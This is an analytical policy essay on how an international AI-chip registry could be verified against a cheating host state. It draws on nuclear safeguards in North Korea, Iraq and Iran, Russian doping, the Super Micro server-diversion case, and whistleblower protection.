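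Claims that chips were scrapped are harder to check because scrapping involves no second party. Baker proposes that inspectors attend the destruction of chips or that unattended cameras record it. Otherwise, inspectors would have to judge whether the number of reported losses was plausible.

There is little evidence to judge the breakage figure by. In one reported fleet of 1,056 GPUs (graphics processors, the family that includes the H100), operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate State H would lose about 1,350 of its 300,000 chips a year, and 20,000 breakages would take nearly 15 years. The H100 has been on sale for only about four years, so on this evidence the last column of the table looks very implausible.

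But 0.45% of 1,056 is fewer than five chips a year, so two or three more failures would have raised the rate by half. The rate also comes from one fleet, and failure rates probably depend on the model, the cooling and how hard the owner runs the chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Many of those chips presumably went back to work after a restart, but if every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year, or 27,000 chips in a stock the size of State H's. State H could write off all 20,000 in one year and claim a lower loss rate than that.

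This test will also become less reliable over time, because owners retire working chips that have become too slow to be worth the electricity, so the number scrapped in the registry's fifth year may have little to do with breakages. Manufacturers' warranty records may be a better test for imported chips, since owners normally return chips that fail early to the supplier. If State H claimed 20,000 early failures and Nvidia had received 900 chips, State H would have to explain why it gave up 19,100 free replacements.

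### How much outsiders can already see

Some of this outside evidence exists without any treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to calculate in July 2026 that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. These figures are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

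They expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound seems too low when a host state is cheating. State H could leave chips out of the registry even if they belonged to a well-known cloud company with a receipt from Nvidia, and those chips would be counted among the 15.7 million.

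According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data, its researchers estimate chip sales volumes mainly from chip makers' revenue and average prices, then divide the chips among owners using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. They can cover much of the market this way because Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. At the end of 2025, five American companies held over 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies just over 5%.

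The data have obvious gaps for a registry, because they leave out smuggled chips and show who owns a chip but not which country it is in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that suppliers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. For State H, the margin of error matters more. Epoch puts the computing power of Google's own chips between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range of about 18% either side of the midpoint. The same margin on State H's 240,000 imports would be more than 40,000 chips, over twice the 20,000 it is hiding. Estimates of this kind could expose a state that hid half its stock, but the inspectorate would need the sellers' actual lists to find 20,000 chips.

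Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder than finding the chips' owners, but it is quickly getting easier. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch had identified the facilities housing 15% of the chips. That figure dates from late 2025, when 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The share was 26% at the end of March 2026 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI Data Center*) and 44% by September, across 86 sites (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database gives the latest estimate, 46% for 3 December 2026.

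That last figure is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. Epoch's researchers rarely know what is inside a building. They usually infer the number of chips from the size of the cooling equipment, and the type of chip from what they think the owner has bought, so the figures for sites and owners are not fully independent.

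A single site for State H's 20,000 hidden chips would draw about 20 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, because cooling equipment of that size looks out of place on a small building. They cite a classifier built by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. But if State H split the chips among twenty sites of 1,000, each would need only air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place. Electricity records might show an unusually steady load, but the electricity company is in State H and may belong to the government.

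### North Korea's first declaration

In two historical cases, outsiders caught states that had falsified their own records, and they did so without depending on arithmetic. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May 1992 it gave the IAEA its opening inventory, which included about 90 grams of plutonium, about 1% of what the agency considers enough for a bomb. North Korea said its scientists had separated the plutonium in 1990, in a single experiment on damaged fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor.

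The first inspectors arrived later that month. They took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the separation, and wiped surfaces inside the equipment. Laboratories abroad then worked out when the separation had happened. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns slowly into another element, americium-241, with half of it changing in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which sets the clock back to zero. After t years, the ratio of new americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

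2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is roughly 5% one year after separation, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have been the same age. Instead they pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The waste was also inconsistent with the declaration. The mixture of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel has been in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. They did not match, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

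The agency asked to visit two places where it suspected North Korea kept undeclared waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, and American officials showed the agency's board satellite photographs of apparent attempts to disguise the sites. North Korea announced in March that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

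The analysis proved that the declared history was wrong but couldn't establish the true one. American intelligence agencies estimated that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The best remaining evidence was the reactor's fuel, whose composition would have shown how long it had been there and so whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed, and nobody outside the country has since been able to determine how much plutonium it had by then.

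### Sochi and the Moscow laboratory

Anti-doping relies on national bodies much as nuclear safeguards do. Each country's agency collects samples from its athletes, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), in Montreal, accredits the laboratories that test them and runs an international database of the results. The Moscow laboratory tested most Russian samples. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, later admitted supplying Russian athletes with a mixture of steroids.

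Insiders exposed the fraud. In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD aired evidence from Vitaly Stepanov, who had worked for the Russian anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya Stepanova, a runner who had doped. WADA set up a commission, which reported in November 2015 that Rodchenkov had ordered the destruction of 1,417 samples shortly before a WADA team came to inspect his laboratory. Rodchenkov resigned, moved to the United States and in May 2016 described the scheme to the *New York Times*. WADA then hired Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate Rodchenkov's claims.

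McLaren reported in July and December 2016 that when a first test in Moscow showed a banned drug, the laboratory told the sports ministry, where a deputy minister decided whether to protect the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database. The database contained false results even though an international body held it, because the laboratory wrote the entries.

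Foreign specialists were working in the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, which made this method too risky, so the Russians swapped the urine instead. At night, staff passed protected athletes' bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. The FSB, Russia's security service, had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. Staff replaced the urine with a clean sample that the same athlete had given months before, and added salt or water so that its density matched the figure on the athlete's form. The sample then passed the test.

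The Sochi bottles later went into storage at a laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland, where Russian officials could not reach them. McLaren's experts found scratches inside the caps from the tools that had opened them. Some samples contained more salt than a human body can produce, and samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA. This was strong evidence that someone had swapped samples, but weaker evidence against particular athletes. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals in sporting disputes, overturned the sanctions on 28 Russians because it found insufficient proof against each of them.

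The Moscow records took longer to expose. The laboratory kept its results in an internal database, which Russian investigators had sealed as evidence in their own criminal case. In October 2017 an unnamed whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the entries for January 2012 to August 2015. In September 2018 WADA lifted its suspension of the Russian anti-doping agency on condition that Russia hand over the original data by the end of the year. A WADA team copied the data in Moscow in January 2019, after the deadline.

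Investigators compared the two versions and found that hundreds of suspicious results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the one Russia supplied. Somebody had also deleted or altered instrument files for those results. Some of the deletions dated from December 2018 and January 2019, after Russia had agreed to hand over the data, and whoever made them had set back computer clocks to hide the timing. The investigators also found planted messages that made it look as if Rodchenkov and his colleagues had falsified results to extort money from athletes.

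WADA had announced in November 2017 that it had a copy of the database, so the Russians who edited the original must have known that someone could compare the two. They may have hoped to persuade a court that the whistleblower's copy was the forgery. Russian officials did claim that Rodchenkov and others had tampered with the database from abroad. Forensic experts could answer this claim because the disks from Moscow still held traces of the deletions. In December 2019 WADA imposed a four-year ban on the Russian flag and Russian officials at major events. A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut the ban to two years but agreed that Russia had failed to deliver authentic data.

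### Evidence the state could not reach

In both cases the state controlled the written record, but other evidence had left its control. North Korea let inspectors leave with samples, apparently without realising how precisely a laboratory could date them. Russia let the Sochi bottles go to Switzerland, and a copy of the Moscow database had left Russia before the last edits to the original. Without this evidence, inspectors would have had to accept North Korea's declaration of 90 grams and Russia's database full of negative tests.

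Chips carry much less physical evidence than plutonium or urine. An inspector can read a chip's serial number and test its cryptographic key, but neither shows where the chip has been. Manufacturers could perhaps add a tamper-resistant counter that recorded how many operations a chip had performed. If State H said that 10,000 chips had been in storage all year, but their counters had gone up by three months' work, the contradiction would be like North Korea's. Until chips have something like this, a chip registry will have to rely mostly on outside copies.

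Such copies are easy to collect if the inspectorate starts early enough. Sellers could deposit their serial-number lists before any state makes its opening declaration, and the inspectorate could keep its own copy of every report, as the IAEA does. The Moscow case suggests that a second copy can lead to a dispute over which version is genuine, and cryptographic logs could help settle it by establishing what an entry said on a given date. The sellers' lists should stay secret until the declarations are in. Otherwise State H could declare only the chips that foreigners already know about.

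State H might guess the contents of the lists anyway, and hide 20,000 chips it had made itself. Nothing on a foreign list would contradict its declaration. The inspectorate would be left with memory purchases, any satellite images of suspicious buildings, and whatever the factory's employees were willing to tell it. Baker suggests giving inspectors broad authority to interview people and a way to receive tips. The Stepanovs and Rodchenkov had all left Russia by the time their accounts became public, so a chip agreement that relies on whistleblowers should settle in advance which member states will take them in.

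## When the officials who run the registry serve the cheating state

In State H, a false registry entry might come from a technician who reports working chips as broken, a clerk in the registry office who accepts the report, or a government auditor who signs it without opening a rack. Any of them might be deceiving the state or following its orders. Foreign inspectors need to know which, because the usual defences against corrupt officials work only if the government wants to catch them.

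### The bribed official and the ordered official

Suppose a cloud company in State H offers a registry clerk $50,000 to leave 500 chips off the books. If an honest government would catch her one time in ten, and prison and a lost career would cost her the equivalent of $1 million, taking the bribe has an expected cost of $100,000, so she does better to refuse. The government can raise that cost by having auditors recheck a sample of her entries, which makes her more likely to be caught, or by increasing the criminal penalty. The company also has a reason not to offer the bribe, since it could lose its operating licence.

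Now suppose the minister tells her to leave out the 500 chips. The auditors work for the same government and can receive the same instruction. The licensing office won't punish a company for following orders, and no prosecutor will open a case over the false entry. If she obeys, she risks almost nothing at home. If she refuses, she may lose her job, and if she tells foreign inspectors, she could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

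A false registry entry looks the same whether the government ordered it or was deceived by it, as the IAEA found in South Korea. The government's response after the discovery is a better guide. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said in November 2026 that it had been investigating several companies, including Super Micro, since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The ministry said Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes, and that it had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help. A government that had ordered the false declarations would be unlikely to ask the FBI to investigate them.

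A cheating state can stage an investigation or make one person take the blame. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him. Khan later said he had taken the blame to save his country. If State H blames a rogue clerk for 500 missing chips, inspectors should ask to interview the clerk.

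### When one ministry owns, promotes and regulates

Officials may not need an order to go along with a false figure if their own ministry gains from it. Suppose State H's industry ministry subsidises the domestic chip factory, owns the largest cloud company and houses the registry office. A registrar who asked hard questions about the factory's output would threaten the project on which his minister's career depends, and he would probably know this without being told.

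Democracies have given one body the job of both promoting and regulating an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1975, and Congress broke it up partly for that reason. Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected Japanese reactors for General Electric, told the Japanese authorities that the Tokyo Electric Power Company had falsified inspection records. The regulator gave the company his name, and Tokyo Electric did not publicly admit the falsifications until 2002. In 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

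A chip agreement could require each state to put its registry office under a different minister from the one who promotes AI, with its own budget. This is cheap and removes the everyday pressure to overlook violations, but it does little against an order from the country's leadership, because both ministers sit in the same cabinet.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's nuclear establishment shows how far a state can take this overlap. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from the 1970s IAEA inspectors checked the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. During the 1980s Iraq also built a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, which employed thousands of people by 1990. Some of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, in undeclared buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq admitted that it had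 also made a few grams of plutonium, some of it by secretly irradiating undeclared uranium in a reactor that the inspectors visited.

The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission owned the declared reactors and dealt with the IAEA. Its vice-chairman, Jafar Dhia Jafar, led the secret enrichment work, which stayed within the commission until a military industry ministry took it over in the late 1980s. The organisation that received the inspectors was therefore also hiding the enrichment work from them. In 1990 Jon Jennekens, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, called Iraq's cooperation exemplary.

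It is less clear how much Iraq's staff knew about the agency's methods. Khidir Hamza, a scientist who had worked in the weapons programme and left Iraq in 1994, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1998 that Iraq had learned about them from an Iraqi physicist who had served as an IAEA inspector. Hamza is a weak witness, since other Iraqi scientists accused him of exaggerating his own role and the programme's progress. But Iraq did not need a spy to learn the basics, because the agency agrees its inspection points with each host, and after ten years of visits the staff at Tuwaitha also knew which doors the inspectors never asked to open.

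The routine helped Iraq in 1990. After invading Kuwait that August, the government planned to seize the highly enriched fuel under safeguards and turn it into a bomb before anybody could react. Inspectors came in November and found the fuel still there. The war interrupted the plan in January 1991. The agency learned of the plan only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents from a chicken farm and said that Kamel had hidden them without the government's knowledge.

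The officials who escort inspectors around State H's data centres would quickly learn the inspectors' habits. If visits came every spring, or always began at the largest site, State H could plan around them. An inspectorate should choose sites at random shortly before each trip and give the escorts the list only on arrival. Random visits would have made it much riskier for Iraq to seize its safeguarded reactor fuel between inspections, though they would not have taken inspectors into its undeclared buildings, which they had no right to enter.

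### What Iran knew about the inspectors' questions

A state can also prepare for inspectors by finding out what they suspect. In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s, and that senior Iranian officials had shared them and used them to prepare cover stories about suspected past work on nuclear weapons. The papers came from an archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018, and the *Journal* got them from the intelligence service of a Middle Eastern country that opposes Iran's nuclear programme. A few days after the report, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, published some of them. Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, dismissed the report and accused Israel of spreading lies.

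For three years the story rested mainly on papers supplied by Iran's enemies. In May 2025 the IAEA told its board that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, repeated this the next month and said it dated back some years. Iran rejected the May report as politically motivated. The claim that Iran had the documents now seems solid, because the agency can recognise its own documents. The claim that Iran used them to write cover stories still depends largely on the captured archive. Nobody has publicly established how Iran got the documents.

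These papers were more useful than a timetable of inspections, because a state that knows what inspectors already have can admit exactly that much and deny the rest. If State H learned that the inspectorate had a satellite photograph of one suspicious warehouse, it could declare the 1,000 chips there, apologise for a clerical error and keep the other 19,000 hidden. Inspectors would then have to decide whether the apology was honest, and their best evidence would no longer contradict State H's declaration.

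An inspectorate can limit the damage by letting only a few people see the evidence on each country and by asking about several sites at once, including some it doesn't suspect. It can't hide everything, because State H's consulates would see the inspectors' visa applications and its customs officers would see their test equipment.

### The Super Micro indictment

If prosecutors are right, private individuals made this kind of advance preparation in the 2026 American case over dummy servers. In March prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the three used a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers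 and had them sent on to China without a licence. When Super Micro's compliance staff came to audit the buyer in August 2025, prosecutors say, they saw dummy machines in a warehouse. The conspirators allegedly used some of the same dummies again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

Some of the alleged deception happened inside Super Micro. As the buyer's orders grew, the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped the buyer control what auditors saw, and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data centre space for its purchases.

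Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He did so under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the charges against them are still untested. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Super Micro is not a defendant and maintains that the alleged conduct broke company policy, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

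In 2024 a member of the company's board reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls, Gerut writes, although prosecutors allege that the scheme was already under way. Eleven transactions is a small sample, but a larger internal audit might also have found nothing if the buyer's papers were false. A second company inquiry, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme.

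If the allegations are true, they would justify some inexpensive checks. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies name in advance everyone who will accompany the inspectors, who can then check credentials at the door. They also recommend that inspectors examine labels for tampering. Inspectors could ask the landlord and the electricity company whether the building has enough space and power for the listed servers. The inspectorate should also choose the auditor itself.

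A stronger check is the random return request, in which the authorities pick chips from the list at random and tell the owner to return them at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. It would immediately expose a dummy server, or a real one that the owner had already sold.

American investigators had search powers, courts and a government that wanted the smugglers caught. If State H itself staged the servers, the escorts' identity cards would be genuine and the electricity company would confirm whatever the ministry wanted. The servers might also be working machines, since the state could borrow them from another site for the day. Return requests and attestation would still be useful, because they test the chip and do not rely on anyone's honesty. State H could refuse to return chips, but inspectors would at least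 see the refusal.

### Regulators in one-party states and in democracies

Some proposals for an AI treaty rely on national regulators who are independent of politicians. Sceptics argue that one-party states cannot have such regulators. The ruling party controls the courts, the prosecutors and the press as well as the regulator, so an official who refuses an improper order has nowhere to appeal. On this view, a Chinese registry office would record whatever the Communist Party's leadership wanted.

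Some false reporting in one-party states seems to be ordered from the top, but much of it comes from lower down. In 2017 a court in Xi'an jailed local environmental officials who had stuffed gauze into air-quality monitors to make the air look cleaner. During its campaign against smog, the central government sent its own inspection teams into the provinces because it did not trust local figures. A party leadership that wanted an accurate chip registry could probably get one, perhaps faster than a government that had to win every case in court.

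China's civil nuclear industry, which people also cite, is weak evidence that a chip agreement could work through state bodies that aren't independent. The IAEA does work with such bodies there, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and China chooses which civil plants to open to inspection, so it has little to gain by cheating at them.

Democratic governments put pressure on record keepers too. Greece's statistical service, then part of the finance ministry, sent the European Union deficit figures that were far too low. In October 2009, a newly elected government raised the forecast for that year's deficit from 3.7% of national output to 12.5%. The European Commission concluded in January 2010 that the figures had been open to political pressure because the service lacked independence. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the US Bureau of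 Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, and accused her without evidence of manipulating the figures. That June, he had dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the supposedly independent body that took over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission.

Political interference with official figures is more likely to be exposed in a democracy. McEntarfer's dismissal was public within hours, and Greece's false figures came out when voters changed the government. Neither is likely in a one-party state. But even in a democracy, exposure can take longer than a training run, which lasts months. Greece had been sending poor figures for years before its government changed, and South Korea was already a democracy when its laser experiment went unreported for four years. It is safer for a chip agreement to assume that registry officials everywhere will do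 as their government says, and inspectors should apply the same checks to Washington's figures as to Beijing's. That would also be easier to negotiate than a treaty that called one side's officials untrustworthy.

### Rotation and outside pay

Rotating officials to new posts every year or two is a standard remedy for bribery. It works because the company must trust the clerk to deliver, and the clerk must trust the company to pay and keep quiet. The economist Klaus Abbink found less bribery in a 2004 laboratory game when officials and firms met new partners in each round. Rotation is less useful when the state orders clerks to falsify the registry, because an order doesn't depend on that trust and each new clerk will receive it too. It might still help a little, since each new clerk is another person who knows about the fraud.

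In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment with the state's regulator, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other staff recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the rest to report falsely that a factory met the limit. This is good evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from data centre operators. But the regulator in Gujarat wanted true readings, so the experiment doesn't show whether these changes would work when the state itself is cheating.

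An international body could go further and appoint the registrar. Greece came close to this in 2010, when Andreas Georgiou left the International Monetary Fund to run the country's new statistical authority. The EU's statistical office accepted his figures, which put the 2009 deficit at more than 15% of national output. Greek prosecutors then pursued him for years on the charge that he had inflated the deficit. They never won a conviction on that charge, but in 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for publishing the figures without his board's approval.

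Georgiou was a Greek citizen and so within reach of Greek courts. Foreign staff are safer, since the state can usually do no more than expel them, but a registry would also need local people who know the language and the industry. A salary paid from outside the country doesn't protect local staff. In Yemen, the Houthi authorities have detained dozens of United Nations employees, nearly all of them Yemenis.

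### Interviews and whistleblowers

Insiders can expose a fraud their government has ordered, but they may be too afraid to talk to inspectors in private. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and even to take them abroad with their families. Iraqi officials usually wanted a minder or a tape recorder in the room. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. An American survey after the invasion found no weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme, so most of those who refused presumably had nothing of the kind to hide, but they had good reason to fear a government that might suspect them of talking.

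Inspectors can make it harder for State H to identify an informant by drawing, say, 40 names by lot at every site and interviewing each person alone for half an hour. If they interview only one engineer and find the hidden servers a week later, State H will know whom to arrest. The treaty would have to make the interviews compulsory, because otherwise State H could tell all 40 people to decline.

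Whistleblowers come forward without waiting for inspectors to ask. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider cheating by well-resourced governments and still expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. They cite strong precedent and note that insiders can speak about many things, including chip production. A simple calculation supports them. If n people know a secret and each has a chance q of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

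1 − (1 − q)^n

If 200 people know about State H's hidden data centre and each has a 1% chance of talking within a year, the chance of a leak in that year is 87%. With 30 people it is 26%. State H can therefore reduce this risk by keeping the group small, which is easier for a warehouse of servers than for a uranium plant.

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but one arrest can frighten many people at once. Thousands of Iraqis worked on the secret nuclear programme in the 1980s, and there is no public record of any of them telling the IAEA before the war. A law against retaliation would not have helped them or the Russian doping whistleblowers much, because the state they feared would have been the one enforcing it. Sugaoka's experience suggests that even in a democracy, reports should go straight to the international body, not through the national regulator.

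Rewards might make people more willing to talk. A 2025 US Senate bill proposed giving people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. That suits a warehouse worker whose employer is breaking the law, but somebody who works for State H's government would need a way out of the country for herself and her family before the money was any use.

Inspectors should also expect some whistleblowers to lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his account in its case for the 2003 war, and he later admitted making it up. A chip whistleblower can at least bring evidence that is easy to check. If she copied 50 serial numbers from a hidden rack, and those numbers appeared in Nvidia's sales records but not in State H's declaration, inspectors would hardly need to rely on her word. If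 the chips came from State H's own factory, inspectors would have to visit the address she gave.

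## When inspectors are kept out and monitoring data is held back

State H can for months keep inspectors from checking an address reported by a whistleblower, without refusing a visit. It can object to the inspectors, delay their visas, show them only the irrelevant half of the building or lock the camera recordings in a ministry safe. Each of these steps can have an innocent explanation, and existing inspection agreements permit several of them.

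### Obstruction without refusal

Inspector designation is the procedure by which a state accepts or refuses named inspectors. Under the 1972 template for nuclear agreements, the IAEA sends the state a person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. If it objects, the agency must propose someone else. The state can also withdraw its acceptance later. If State H took the full 30 days to refuse each of three chip specialists, it could delay the appointment of a specialist by 90 days. The inspectorate could usually send someone State H had already accepted, so this tactic works best in the first months of an agreement, or when a visit needs a rare skill such as reading network logs. Repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the agency's board, but the template sets no threshold for how many refusals are too many.

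The Additional Protocol closed part of this gap. A state that does not reject a proposed inspector within three months is treated as having accepted them. It must issue a visa within a month of a request, and the visa must allow repeated entry for at least a year. A chip agreement should go further and require each state to accept a large pool of inspectors, and issue their visas, before the registry opens.

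Disputes over visas and flights can stop inspections even between equals. In August 2022 Russia suspended American inspections under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It argued that Western sanctions had made it hard for Russian inspectors to get visas and flights to the United States, so that only one side could inspect. The United States disputed this. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

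Once inspectors arrive, the state can limit where they go and how many of them enter. In 1996 the UN inspectors disarming Iraq agreed to send no more than four people at first into sites that Iraq called sensitive. In 1998 they accepted special rules, including an escort of diplomats, for eight "presidential sites" with more than 1,000 buildings in total. State H could call two of a data centre's eight halls military and show inspectors only the other six. Escorts can also slow a visit, even though the nuclear template forbids them to delay inspectors. If a site closes at 5 p.m., an escort who can't find a key at 4 p.m. can delay the inspection until morning.

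Domestic law can block access to data as well as keep inspectors out. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the government's approval. A treaty could require the government to give that approval in advance, but a data centre operator asked for its logs would probably still wait for a ministry to agree.

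Avellar and Grunewald describe a remote check, requiring no visa, that measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server nearby. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 km. A dishonest operator can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. Avellar and Grunewald also consider live video tours, though operators could stage them or feed the auditor AI-generated video. State H could block the connection in either case. An inspectorate would notice the lost connection at once, which is an advantage over waiting for a visa, but it would learn nothing about chips that State H had never registered.

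### Iran's recordings, 2021 to 2023

Iran has used most of these methods against the IAEA. Its basic safeguards agreement gives inspectors access to declared nuclear plants. Under the 2015 nuclear deal it also applied the Additional Protocol and let the agency install cameras in the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After the United States left the deal and restored sanctions, Iran's parliament passed a law to end these extra measures, and Iran stopped them on 23 February 2021.

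Two days earlier Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had negotiated a compromise in Tehran. Certain monitoring equipment would keep running for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings, handing them to the agency if sanctions ended and erasing them if not. Iran extended the arrangement by a month, to 24 June, and then stopped answering questions about it. In September it let the agency's technicians service the cameras and replace the memory cards, which stayed in Iran under the seals of both sides. Nobody outside the country had watched the recordings. Western governments dropped a planned rebuke at the IAEA's board after Iran agreed to prolong the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

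The seals could not guarantee that the recordings existed. Saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, and Iran took down its four cameras. When the International Atomic Energy Agency examined them that September, one camera's memory unit was missing. Iran did not agree to new cameras there until December.

In June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency reinstalled some cameras at workshops in Isfahan in 2023 but did not get their recordings. That September Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced core group for the country. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the step unprecedented, though Iran's agreement with the agency gave it the right to do this.

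Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, so the agency could keep a good account of the uranium. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and it had verified 432.9 kg of that itself. But it could not tell how many centrifuges Iran had made. Iran first cut the measures that went beyond the basic agreement, and it had never ratified the protocol. A chip agreement that made factory cameras voluntary would make it easier for State H to do the same.

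### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iranian lawmakers voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation, according to UN News (2025), and the president signed the law a week later. Grossi, the agency's head, replied that a state can't suspend a safeguards agreement.

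In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn, according to the IAEA (2025), but not to the bombed ones. The board passed another resolution on 20 November, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. New American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 stopped the inspections again.

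Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors entered only the three at the Bushehr power station during the reporting period. Ten others had escaped the 2025 strikes, but Iran did not let inspectors into those either.

Iran told the agency in February that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This is believable for collapsed tunnels, which may be dangerous to enter, but less convincing for an intact research reactor in Tehran. Physical danger also did not always keep inspectors out. Strikes in the spring of 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, yet Iran helped inspectors visit the plant on 1–3 June.

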